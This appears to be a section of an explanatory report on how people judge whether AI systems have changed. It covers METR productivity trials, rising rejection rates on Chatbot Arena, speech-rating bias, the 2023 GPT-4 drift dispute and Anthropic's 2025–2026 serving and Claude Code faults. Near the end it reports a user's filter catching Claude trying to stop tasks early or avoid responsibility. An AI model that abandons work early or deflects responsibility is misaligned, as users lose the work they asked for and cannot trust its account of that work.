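People did better in an earlier experiment, reported in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020). Its 153 participants looked at three rounds of 30 images in which an AI system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, which let them control the number of errors. Accuracy rose from 70% to 80% and then 90% for some participants, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. Everyone saw 18 errors in total.

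At the end, participants rated how the system had changed on a five-point scale. On average, those who had seen accuracy rise gave the most positive ratings, those who had seen it fall gave the least positive, and the constant group was in between. The rise was easier to notice than the fall. Accuracy had changed by the same amount in both groups, but relative to the spread of the answers, the rising group's average was nearly three times as far from the constant group's as the falling group's was. The experiment does not explain this difference.

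About half the participants also had to correct the boxes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections. They judged the system less accurate than the other participants did, whether or not it improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting the errors made them more memorable. But making corrections had no detectable effect on how much people thought the system had changed. An editor who corrects an assistant's drafts may therefore rate it lower than a colleague who only reads them, though both may still be right that it has improved.

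The two experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Mohanty and colleagues | Honeycutt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this the same model as before? | How much has the system changed? |
| Examples seen before answering | One portrait with each model | 90 images in three rounds |
| Recognising an error | Hard, because it meant matching faces in old photographs | Easy, because it meant checking boxes for faces |
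| Pattern of change | Random from trial to trial | Steady, in one direction |
| Main result | Share of individual answers that were right | Average answer in each group |

Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most. Seeing many examples and being able to recognise errors probably both helped, and Honeycutt and colleagues excluded four people who recognised too few errors. The results are also less contradictory than they seem, as the last row shows. Mohanty and colleagues' participants also got the direction right in their average ratings, and Honeycutt and colleagues did not report how many individuals got it right.

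### Imagining the work without AI

People also judge AI tools by how long the work would have taken without them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested such judgements for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They paid 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. After the programmers listed their tasks, a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models available in the first half of 2025.

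Before starting, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Among experts who had not taken part, 34 economists predicted a 39% reduction and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The programmers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest, but were wrong about the difference AI would make. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

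A programmer who does a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it, so the reference point is imagined. Suppose a task takes 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without. A programmer who believes that AI saved 20% of the time is implicitly assuming that the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it (119 ÷ 0.8), which is almost 50% too high. The programmers in the trial may also have misremembered how long they spent with AI, and the trial does not separate the two errors.

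Screen recordings suggest how a slower method might feel faster. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share giving instructions, checking the output and waiting. Some said the work took less effort. People may mistake easier work for faster work, but Becker and colleagues did not establish that this caused the error.

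The slowdown was measured with programmers who knew their projects extremely well, which left AI less to contribute, and with models that are now old. Becker and colleagues warned against assuming that AI slows down most programmers or that later models would have the same effect.

### What METR has found since

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. The returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks where they could use AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, according to METR (2026). Both estimates are compatible with no effect, because the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits.

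Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called these results unreliable, mainly because more programmers now refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so the real saving was probably larger. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of about 20% after trying to adjust for the missing tasks and programmers, though its author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a high figure.

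One programmer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Getting used to AI had made the comparison with unaided work harder to run and to imagine.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. METR (2026) had expected two of the questions about value to produce roughly equivalent answers. They did not, which suggests that respondents imagined different alternatives for different questions. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

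In another project, METR (2026) had an AI model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, using 5,305 records of programming sessions by seven staff members. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The reference point was still a guess, made by the model instead of the programmer.

Comparing two groups who do the same task removes the need to guess. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered only one task, so the figure may not hold for other work, but it does not depend on anyone's impression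 of either model.

### When an unaided impression is worth something

Impressions are most useful when the change is large. Suppose an assistant starts making mistakes on 15% of requests instead of 10%. A user who makes 20 requests before the change and 20 after it should expect two mistakes before and three after. But there is about a 41% chance that, by luck, the user will see the same number of mistakes or fewer after the change. With 200 requests on each side, that chance falls to about 7%. If the error rate had risen to 40% instead, the chance would be less than 2% even with 20 requests on each side. These figures assume that the user recognises and remembers every mistake, so a real user would do worse.

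It also helps if the requests stay the same. Someone who has an assistant prepare the same kind of sales report every Monday is more likely to notice a decline than someone who asks for a poem one week and a tax calculation the next. A short interval also helps, because the user can still remember the earlier answers and has had little time to adapt to better ones. Programmers who used Claude Code heavily every day were in a good position to notice its decline in spring 2026.

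Impressions from many people are more reliable than one person's if their errors are independent. One user may happen to ask hard questions this week while another asks easy ones, and averaging their ratings cancels out much of this luck. Averaging doesn't cancel out an error they share. The programmers in METR's first trial and the 88 outside experts were, on average, wrong about the direction of AI's effect, and asking a thousand more people with the same beliefs would probably have narrowed the margin of error without correcting the answer.

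A user's impression is weak evidence of a small change, or of a change over months in which their work has also changed. It is weaker still if they have never seen the alternative, such as the same work done without AI. In these cases, a complaint is a good reason to test the system but a poor predictor of the result. Even a large number of complaints is weak evidence if everyone's standards have risen together.

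## Whether people's standards for AI rise: votes on unchanged models

Visitors to Chatbot Arena judged many unchanged models for months without knowing which ones they were, so their votes can help show whether standards rise.

Chen and colleagues analysed the site's public voting log in a preprint from November 2026. They kept only votes on pairs of frozen models (33 dated snapshots and 73 models with published weights) and left out 23 aliases. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, from May 2023 to August 2024. Over that time, voters became more likely to reject both answers from the same two models. In 2024, voters who chose an answer picked the stronger model's as often at the end as at the start.

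### Rejecting both answers

Chen and colleagues describe the standard behind a "both are bad" vote as a threshold, the lowest quality the voter will accept:

the voter rejects both answers if perceived quality of the better answer < threshold

Suppose a voter rates the quality of two answers at 62 and 55 on a made-up scale from 0 to 100. If the voter's threshold for an acceptable answer is 60, the first answer wins the vote. If the threshold rises to 65, the voter rejects both, even though they still think the first is better.

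Voters can also reject the same two models more often without raising their threshold, if they check more closely or the answers get worse. Answers may get worse because people ask harder questions or the website runs the models with different settings. Chen and colleagues count closer checking as part of a rising standard, but they tried to rule out changes in the questions, the settings and the website.

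The threshold model doesn't by itself predict how often the stronger model wins the remaining decisive votes. Suppose the stronger model wins 67 of 100 decisive votes, and a higher threshold turns ten of them into "both are bad". If the stronger model won those ten at its usual rate, its share stays at 67%. If the ten were split evenly, it keeps 62 of the remaining 90, or 69%. Chen and colleagues expected a stable share because a choice between two answers depends little on the voter's standard. If voters had become careless or confused, the stronger model's share would have fallen towards 50%.

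### Comparing each pair with itself

The share of rejections across the whole site is misleading because better models kept joining. Suppose that in May all 100 votes are on one pair of weak models, and voters reject both answers 20 times. A year later, voters reject both answers in six of 20 votes on that pair and in 14 of 80 votes on a new, stronger pair. The site's overall share is still 20%, but the old pair's share has risen from 20% to 30%.

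Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each pair its own starting level and estimating one monthly change, β, for all pairs:

chance of "both are bad" = the pair's own level + β × months since May 2023

The pair's own level accounts for how good its two models are, so β depends only on how verdicts on the same two models change over time. Few pairs lasted the whole period. Half the votes were on pairs that appeared in the log for about two months or less, so the long trend comes from many short, overlapping ones. Votes from 2024 make up 92% of the log.

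### Harsher verdicts, same ranking

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval about 1.4 to 2.1). The share averaged 17.1%. In the 2024 votes alone, it rose by 1.91 points a month.

Chen and colleagues also estimated each month separately. Compared with May 2023, the share was up 6.5 points in December of that year and 17.8 points in August 2024. That is an average rise of about 1.2 points a month over the whole period, less than 1.71. The two methods weight the votes differently, so the direction of the change is more certain than its speed.

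Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The rejection rate rose for all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. Two of them, the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 against Claude 2.0 and against GPT-3.5, were among the stronger pairs available in 2023. The fourteen results are not independent, because some pairs share a model and anything that affected the whole site would have affected every pair.

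The extra "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes, which fell by 1.62 points a month, while ties hardly changed. When voters chose between models of clearly different strength, they picked the stronger one about two-thirds of the time. The trend in that share was 0.00 points a month in 2024. Over the seven and a half months of data from that year, the share could have risen or fallen by up to 1.9 points, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

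In 2024, users could still tell better answers from worse ones, but they more often found neither good enough. An article in the newspaper Rzeczpospolita, *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, misreported this result, saying that users could no longer tell the difference.

The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023. In the first months, it fell as far as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level. It then partly recovered, and from December onwards it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. Voters cast few votes in those early months, and on a small set of models, so the fall may be weak evidence about voters in general. But because of it, the evidence for stable relative judgements comes only from 2024.

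Across the whole site, harsher voting roughly offset the improvement in models. A typical model from August 2024 would have been expected to beat one from May 2023 in about 78% of votes, counting a tie as half. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

### Returning voters and newcomers

The votes could have become harsher simply because different people were voting. Early visitors may have been enthusiasts who forgave mistakes, and later ones sceptics. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared each voter's earlier and later votes, using an identifier that the site derived from the voter's network address.

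Among the 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month, rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. These identifiers were only 6% of the total but accounted for 29% of the votes. A stricter comparison used only cases in which the same identifier judged the same two models more than a month apart. Rejections in these cases rose by 2.30 points a month, but with only 11,642 votes, the confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 3.6.

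Practice on the site explains some of the change. In any given month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 points more likely to reject both answers than those who had voted less. But after Chen and colleagues accounted for the number of earlier votes, returning voters still became 1.50 points more likely each month to reject both answers.

Later newcomers were harsher too. For each month later that an identifier first appeared, its first recorded vote was 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject the same pair of models. These voters had no recorded practice on Arena, so they may have brought higher standards from using AI elsewhere. Later newcomers may also have been different kinds of people, a problem that the comparison of returning voters avoids.

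A network address only roughly identifies a person. People in an office or a family may share one, so the results for "the same voter" may combine votes from several people. Someone who votes from home and later from a café can be counted as a new voter, so the results for "newcomers" may include people who have voted before.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether seeing strong models in one vote made people harsher in the next, and found no such effect. Arena chose the models, so voters could not seek out strong ones. When the better model in the previous vote was 100 rating points stronger, the chance of a rejection was 0.11 percentage points lower, well within the margin of error. When comparing votes by the same person, it was 0.25 percentage points lower. This fits adaptation-level theory, in which one more answer barely moves a person's standard.

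### Questions, settings and the website

Chen and colleagues tested whether something other than the voters could explain the rise. The table shows some of their results. Its last column is each monthly rise divided by the average share of rejections in the same votes.

| Votes included | Rise per month (points) | Average share of "both are bad" | Rise relative to that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of frozen models | 1.71 | 17.1% | 10% |
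| Easy English requests with a single answer from each model | 1.30 | 14.7% | 9% |
| Two dated OpenAI or Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 | 13.0% | 11% |
| Two models with published weights | 2.12 | 23.2% | 9% |
| Two models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 11.9% | 10% |
| All pairs, counting only change between edits to the voting page | 1.03 | 17.1% | 6% |
| All pairs, without the last week | 1.56 | 16.9% | 9% |

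The most obvious alternative explanation is that the questions got harder. The log contains no prompts or answers, but it records the language of each prompt, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven labels such as "complexity" and "domain knowledge". An AI model assigned those labels afterwards using one set of criteria, so their meaning did not change over the period. Allowing for all these features reduced the rise only slightly, from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. The rise also appeared in each of the seven most common languages.

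The labels are crude, though. A request for a dinner plan and one for a legal argument might both count as complex, so requests could become harder without changing label. All the recorded features of the prompts and conversations together explained only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. Chen and colleagues calculated that, under one common assumption about hidden features, prompts would have to explain about 23% of the variation to account for the whole rise. Harder questions are therefore unlikely to explain all of the rise, but they could explain part of it.

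A better test would look at people asking the same thing on different dates. Chen and colleagues tried something similar with prompts marked in the log as frequently repeated. They estimated a rise of 1.61 points a month, but the confidence interval includes zero, and the mix of repeated prompts may have changed.

Changed settings are another possible explanation. A frozen model can give different answers if the website or the vendor changes its system prompt or limits how much it writes. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this in the length of the answers. Only eight of the 40 models they checked had a stable length by their strict rule. For example, Llama 3 70B's answers grew by 5.9% a month, while Claude 3 Opus's shrank by 3.2% a month. Users may have caused some of these changes by asking for different things, and settings can change without affecting length.

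For pairs of stable models, rejections rose by 1.16 points a month, about a third less than the main estimate. But voters rejected these models less often to begin with, and relative to that lower share, the rise was about the same as for all pairs. The smaller rise in points therefore gives little reason to think that changed settings caused part of the overall rise.

The voting page's public source code also changed during the period, with 56 edits, eleven of them to at least 50 lines. Chen and colleagues estimated how far rejections jumped at each of the eleven larger edits and at 36 dates with no major edit nearby. The average jump was 1.6 points in both cases. When they measured only the change between one edit and the next, rejections still rose by 1.03 points a month counting all 56 edits, and by 2.61 counting only the larger ones. So edits to the page probably don't explain the rise,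 although the estimate of its size depends on how the researchers handle them.

On 7 August 2024, at the start of the last week of data, daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500, and the chance of a rejection on the same pairs jumped by 8.7 points. People's standards are unlikely to have risen that much overnight. An influx of new visitors or unusual requests seems more plausible, though the log does not show the cause. Without that week, rejections rose by 1.56 points a month, so the overall finding does not depend on it. But the log covers only the first two weeks of August, so the jump must have inflated that month's figures, including the 17.8-point rise since May 2023.

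### What remains uncertain

Voters who raise their standards and voters who check answers more closely cast the same votes, so researchers cannot tell from the log which change occurred. The difference matters when deciding whether to trust the newer votes. If voters in 2024 noticed false statements that voters in 2023 had missed, the later votes were more accurate. If they rejected answers that would still have served their purpose, they had become harder to please. Chen and colleagues suggest showing people answers with known faults to distinguish the two.

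It is also uncertain whether better models caused the change. The average rating of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the votes equally well. For instance, people may have read more about AI's mistakes or depended on AI for more important work. Rejections also did not jump consistently when a new best model arrived. They fell by 1.3 points around the release of a new GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, but rose by 5.0 points around the release of GPT-4o in May.

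An experiment could settle this. Researchers could give some people stronger AI and others weaker AI to use for a while, then ask everyone to judge the same saved answers. If better AI raises standards, the people who used the stronger AI should reject more of the answers. Chen and colleagues propose such an experiment but have not run it.

The votes end in August 2024, more than two years before the preprint appeared. The rise cannot continue at the same rate forever, because at 1.71 percentage points a month, a pair's rejection rate would go from 20% to 100% in under four years. Arena's voters also chose to spend time comparing AI models, so an office worker who uses one assistant and seldom sees another may adapt much less.

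No independent team appears to have repeated the analysis. Other researchers can check the calculations because the voting log is public, but they would need newer votes to test whether standards are still rising.

### Re-anchoring

Re-anchoring corrects absolute verdicts from different dates by using verdicts on unchanged models from the same dates. Suppose an office wants to know whether its assistant improved between March and September. In both months, staff judge anonymous answers from the assistant and from two frozen models, and mark each answer as acceptable or not. The invented results are:

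| | Rejected in March | Rejected in September | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model A | 20% | 26% | +6 |
| Frozen model B | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| The assistant | 15% | 18% | +3 |

On its own, the assistant's result suggests a decline. To correct it, the office would:

1. work out the average change for the frozen models, which is (6 + 10) ÷ 2 = 8 points
2. subtract this from the assistant's September result, which gives 18 − 8 = 10%
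3. compare the corrected 10% with the 15% from March.

By March's standard, the assistant has improved by 5 points. The office can make this correction without knowing why staff rejected more answers from the frozen models. The correction also removes the effect of harder requests, provided they became harder for all three models to the same extent.

Subtraction assumes that the shift is the same number of points for every model. But in the Arena data, rejections tended to rise by more points for models that voters rejected more often. The office could instead assume that rejections rose by the same proportion for every model. The frozen models' average went from 25% to 33%, or 1.32 times as high, so the assistant's corrected result would be 18 ÷ 1.32 = 13.6%. The assistant still does better than in March, but by only 1.4 points. If the two methods pointed in opposite directions, the office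 would have little basis for saying that the assistant had changed.

Chen and colleagues tested the subtraction method on 18 frozen models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Rejections had risen significantly for 17 of them, so a vendor watching only its own model would probably have concluded that the model was getting worse. For each model, the researchers estimated the monthly shift from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that shift from the verdicts on pairs that did. A real decline in one model would not have affected its correction, so the decline would still have shown up afterwards.

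The correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall. This is strong evidence that most of the change was common to all the models, so 17 separate declines are very unlikely. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because harder questions across the site could also have affected every model.

Re-anchoring requires old models to stay available. Arena had deactivated 205 of 243 models without explanation, according to a study by researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton and MIT that The Decoder covered in *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*. Arena disputes the study's claims. An office can run its own test without relying on a website if it saves answers from March and has staff judge them again in September. The requests then stay the same, whereas a frozen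 model would receive whatever requests people are making by September.

Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the uncorrected result too. An assistant that meets March's standard may no longer be good enough for the work people need to do in September.

### Ratings of synthetic speech

Researchers who build synthetic voices had already met a similar problem. They usually ask listeners to rate recordings from 1 to 5 and average the ratings into a mean opinion score. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) asked listeners to re-rate leading systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a speech contest, alongside four modern ones. The older systems scored one point lower than in 2013, though their recordings can't have got worse.

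Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, point out that the three older systems stayed in the same order. But a significant difference between two of them disappeared, perhaps because listeners needed more of the scale for the modern voices. Listeners may have given lower scores because they heard better voices in the same test or because they had grown used to better voices over the years. Le Maguer and his co-authors later ran four experiments based on the same contest. According to ADAPT Centre's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, these showed that a system's score depends on the quality of the other systems in the test.

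Cooper and Yamagishi studied the effect of the other voices directly. They started with a large test in which 304 listeners had rated 187 systems, a few of which were recordings of real people. They then gave 200 new listeners smaller tests containing only the top 93, 46, 23 or 11 systems, and each listener took only one test.

In the original test, nobody gave any of the top 11 systems the lowest rating. Listeners who heard only those 11 gave the lowest rating many times. They seem to have spread their ratings across the scale to cover whatever they heard, much as Parducci's range–frequency theory predicts. But they still gave high ratings more often than low ones, so absolute quality still had some effect on their judgements.

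The biggest fall in each of the four tests was between 0.89 and 1.28 points. Chance may explain part of this, because Cooper and Yamagishi chose the top systems by their original scores, some of which were probably too high by chance. A cleaner comparison comes from two new tests of the same design, in which one system from 2011 scored 0.39 points lower among the top 11 systems than among the top 23.

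A narrower range of voices also helped listeners tell good systems apart. Among the top 11 systems, only two pairs differed significantly in the original test, while 25 did in the smallest new test. A large gap between two systems' scores may therefore mean only that the test included nothing much worse than either.

Tacotron 2, a speech system from Google, scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Cooper and Yamagishi warn against treating these scores as evidence of a decline, because the studies used different listeners, sentences and versions of the system. They suggest that the later scores may be lower partly because the competing systems were better.

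In the speech tests, listeners heard many voices in one session and adjusted their ratings to that set. The change among Arena's voters built up over months and did not depend on the models in their previous vote. Both findings are reasons to be cautious about absolute scores, but they may have different causes.

Cooper and Yamagishi's tests also suggest a limit to re-anchoring. The worst systems' scores fell the most, while some of the best systems scored slightly higher than before. Adjusting a strong system's score for a weak system's fall would therefore have made the strong system appear to have improved. Cooper and Yamagishi also cite experiments in which fixed comparison recordings did not keep scores stable when the mix of other recordings changed. An office that re-anchors its ratings should choose frozen models about as good as its assistant and keep the rest of the test as similar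 as possible from one date to the next.

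## Checking whether the system itself changed

Voters on Chatbot Arena became harsher towards models that had not changed, but a complaint may have a simpler cause: the product is different. A user can test for this without first working out whether their own standards have risen. The right test depends on which of three layers changed:

- the model's weights, which the vendor can alter by training the model further
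- the serving, which means the computers and software that run the weights, direct each request to a server and pick each word of the answer
- the harness around the model.

Choosing a dated version holds only the weights still.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

A 2023 study seemed to confirm users' complaints that GPT-4 had got worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same questions. One test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called a complete reversal.

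All 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always "prime". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". The all-prime test therefore favoured the March version, though neither version could reliably tell primes from composites.

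Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished between a model's capability, which is what it can do with a suitable prompt, and its behaviour, which is what it does with a particular prompt. Capabilities come mainly from the long and expensive first stage of training. Vendors regularly adjust behaviour afterwards through fine-tuning, which is much cheaper. They thought the paper had found changes in behaviour but no evidence of lost capability.

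Chen, Zaharia and Zou added 500 composite numbers to the revised paper in October 2023. Its results for GPT-4 were:

| | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Primes labelled correctly | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites labelled correctly | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All numbers labelled correctly | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The June version did barely better than a program that always answers "composite", which would score 50%. The March version's 70% on composites does not necessarily contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, because they had left out every composite with a factor below 30, while the revised test drew on all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5, so a program that checked only the last digit and called every other number prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. The fall to 51% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 had lost any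 real skill at recognising primes.

GPT-4 had also stopped showing its working. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, but the average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou repeated the test without that instruction, the gap between the versions narrowed from 33 points to about 9.

Another test shows the effect of the missing steps more clearly. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 leads to 1 + 9 = 10 and then to 1 + 0 = 1. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy at counting happy numbers fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, because the June version no longer reasoned when asked to. Without that request, accuracy rose from 27.0% to 32.0%.

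The code test had a similar problem. Chen, Zaharia and Zou sent answers to 50 easy programming problems straight to a website that runs and checks code. The share that ran and passed fell from 52% for the earlier version to 10% for the June version, which had added formatting marks that stopped its code from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test had not checked whether the code itself was correct. The revised paper removed the extra text and checked the code again. This time the share that passed rose from 52% for the earlier version to 70% for the June version.

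A programmer who copied the code out by hand would have found the June version better, but it would have broken the product of a company whose software ran the answers automatically. The company could fairly have complained, because the prompt had asked for code only. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that changed behaviour can hurt users as much as lost capability can.

Other results were mixed. GPT-4's score on medical exam questions fell from 86.6% to 82.1%, while its score on questions that required combining several facts rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. The paper shows that GPT-4 changed a great deal in three months, but not that it got worse overall or that these changes caused the complaints. At the time, Willison thought people were probably noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, he also criticised OpenAI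 for the lack of release notes, which made it hard for users to check whether the model had changed.

### Serving faults in 2025

A model can give worse answers even if its weights stay the same. In early August 2025, users began to report poor answers from Claude, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced them to three faults in the systems that serve the model.

From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 (0.8% at first) went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers, which unintentionally raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so one user could get a run of poor answers while a colleague got none.

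On 25 August, Anthropic introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other could make the system discard the most likely next word. This second fault was intermittent, so the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

Small tests can easily miss faults like these. If 0.8% of requests go wrong at random, a test of 100 prompts has about a 45% chance of never triggering the fault. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

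Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first reports. Its public status page entry, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September. A status page that lists no problems is therefore weak evidence that a user's complaint is mistaken.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

The faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 were in the harness. Anthropic blamed three changes, each made for a different reason.

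On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had seemed only slightly less capable and much faster. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and on 7 April it reversed the change.

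On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make it quicker to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The bug probably also made people reach their usage limits sooner, because the system had to reprocess more text.

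The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to find the cause. It released a fix on 10 April. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison had 11 of them open when he read its account. He estimated that he spent more time in them than in new sessions.

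On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls (actions such as reading a file) and usually to 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but in one test from a later, broader set, the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

The dates show why users gave such different accounts:

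| Period in 2026 | Faults present | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower default effort | People who kept the default |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower default effort and lost reasoning | People who kept the default or returned to idle sessions |
| 7–9 April | Lost reasoning | People who returned to idle sessions |
| 10–15 April | None of the three | Nobody, if they had installed the fix |
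| 16–19 April | Limit on text length | Claude Code users in general |

A programmer who always chose high effort and never left a session idle could have noticed nothing until 16 April. A colleague using the default settings could have had six bad weeks, with a short break. Together, their complaints would look like a gradual, uneven decline, although each fault began on a particular day. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback.

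Anthropic says its API, which lets programmers use the models directly, was not affected. A team that tested only the API would therefore have found nothing wrong, even while its staff struggled with Claude Code.

### The users' evidence

Before Anthropic published its explanation, users had only their own experience and records. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a research manager at Microsoft complained that Claude Code was sloppy and ignored instructions even at maximum effort. The lower default effort could not explain his experience, but the bug in idle sessions might. Some of the users who suspected Anthropic of weakening Claude on purpose thought the company was short of computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response and that several said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

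The most detailed evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, the AMD director who wrote that Claude had "regressed". PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that a LinkedIn link connected her to the GitHub account that posted the complaint. Her audit covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*.

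A report with the same counts, benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), gives the method and describes the logs as its author's own. The audit therefore seems to cover one person's work. He had Claude analyse the logs and write the report. Some of its figures are:

| | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
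| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These records are better evidence than a general impression because they count what Claude Code did at the time. They fit the complaint that it had begun to edit files without first understanding them. But they do not match Anthropic's explanation closely. Much of the decline came in February, before any of the three changes, and the logs end on 1 April, before the limit on text length took effect.

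One possible reason is a change in how Claude reasoned. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News that from 9 February, with the release of Opus 4.6, Claude itself set how long it reasoned on each task. He also rejected the audit's claim that quality fell because Anthropic had started to hide Claude's reasoning, saying that hiding it changed only what users saw.

The work had also changed. In February, benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March he increased this to at least five, and sometimes more than ten, across ten projects. Judging from the percentages, the first period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the third. The number of files read per edit had already fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first and second weeks, within the period that the report treats as good, so it evidently varies a lot with the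 task.

The report also counts 173 occasions after 8 March when a filter caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility, and none before. But benvanik built the filter in response to this behaviour, so the earlier zero is weak evidence that Claude changed.

The audit gave Anthropic good reason to investigate, but it could not identify the cause. That required repeating the same tasks with one setting changed at a time, as Anthropic did when it removed lines from the system prompt one by one and measured the effect of each.

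### A paired test for degradation

A user with a fixed set of tasks can compare two versions item by item. For this, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues recommend a form of McNemar's test in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (2026). The test uses only the items on which the versions disagree, counting an item as a loss if only the old version passed it and as a gain if only the new one did. If neither version is better overall, losses and gains are equally likely.

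Suppose a team runs 200 tasks on the versions from March and September (the results are invented):

| | September version passes | September version fails |
|---|---|---|
| March version passes | 130 | 20 |
| March version fails | 8 | 42 |

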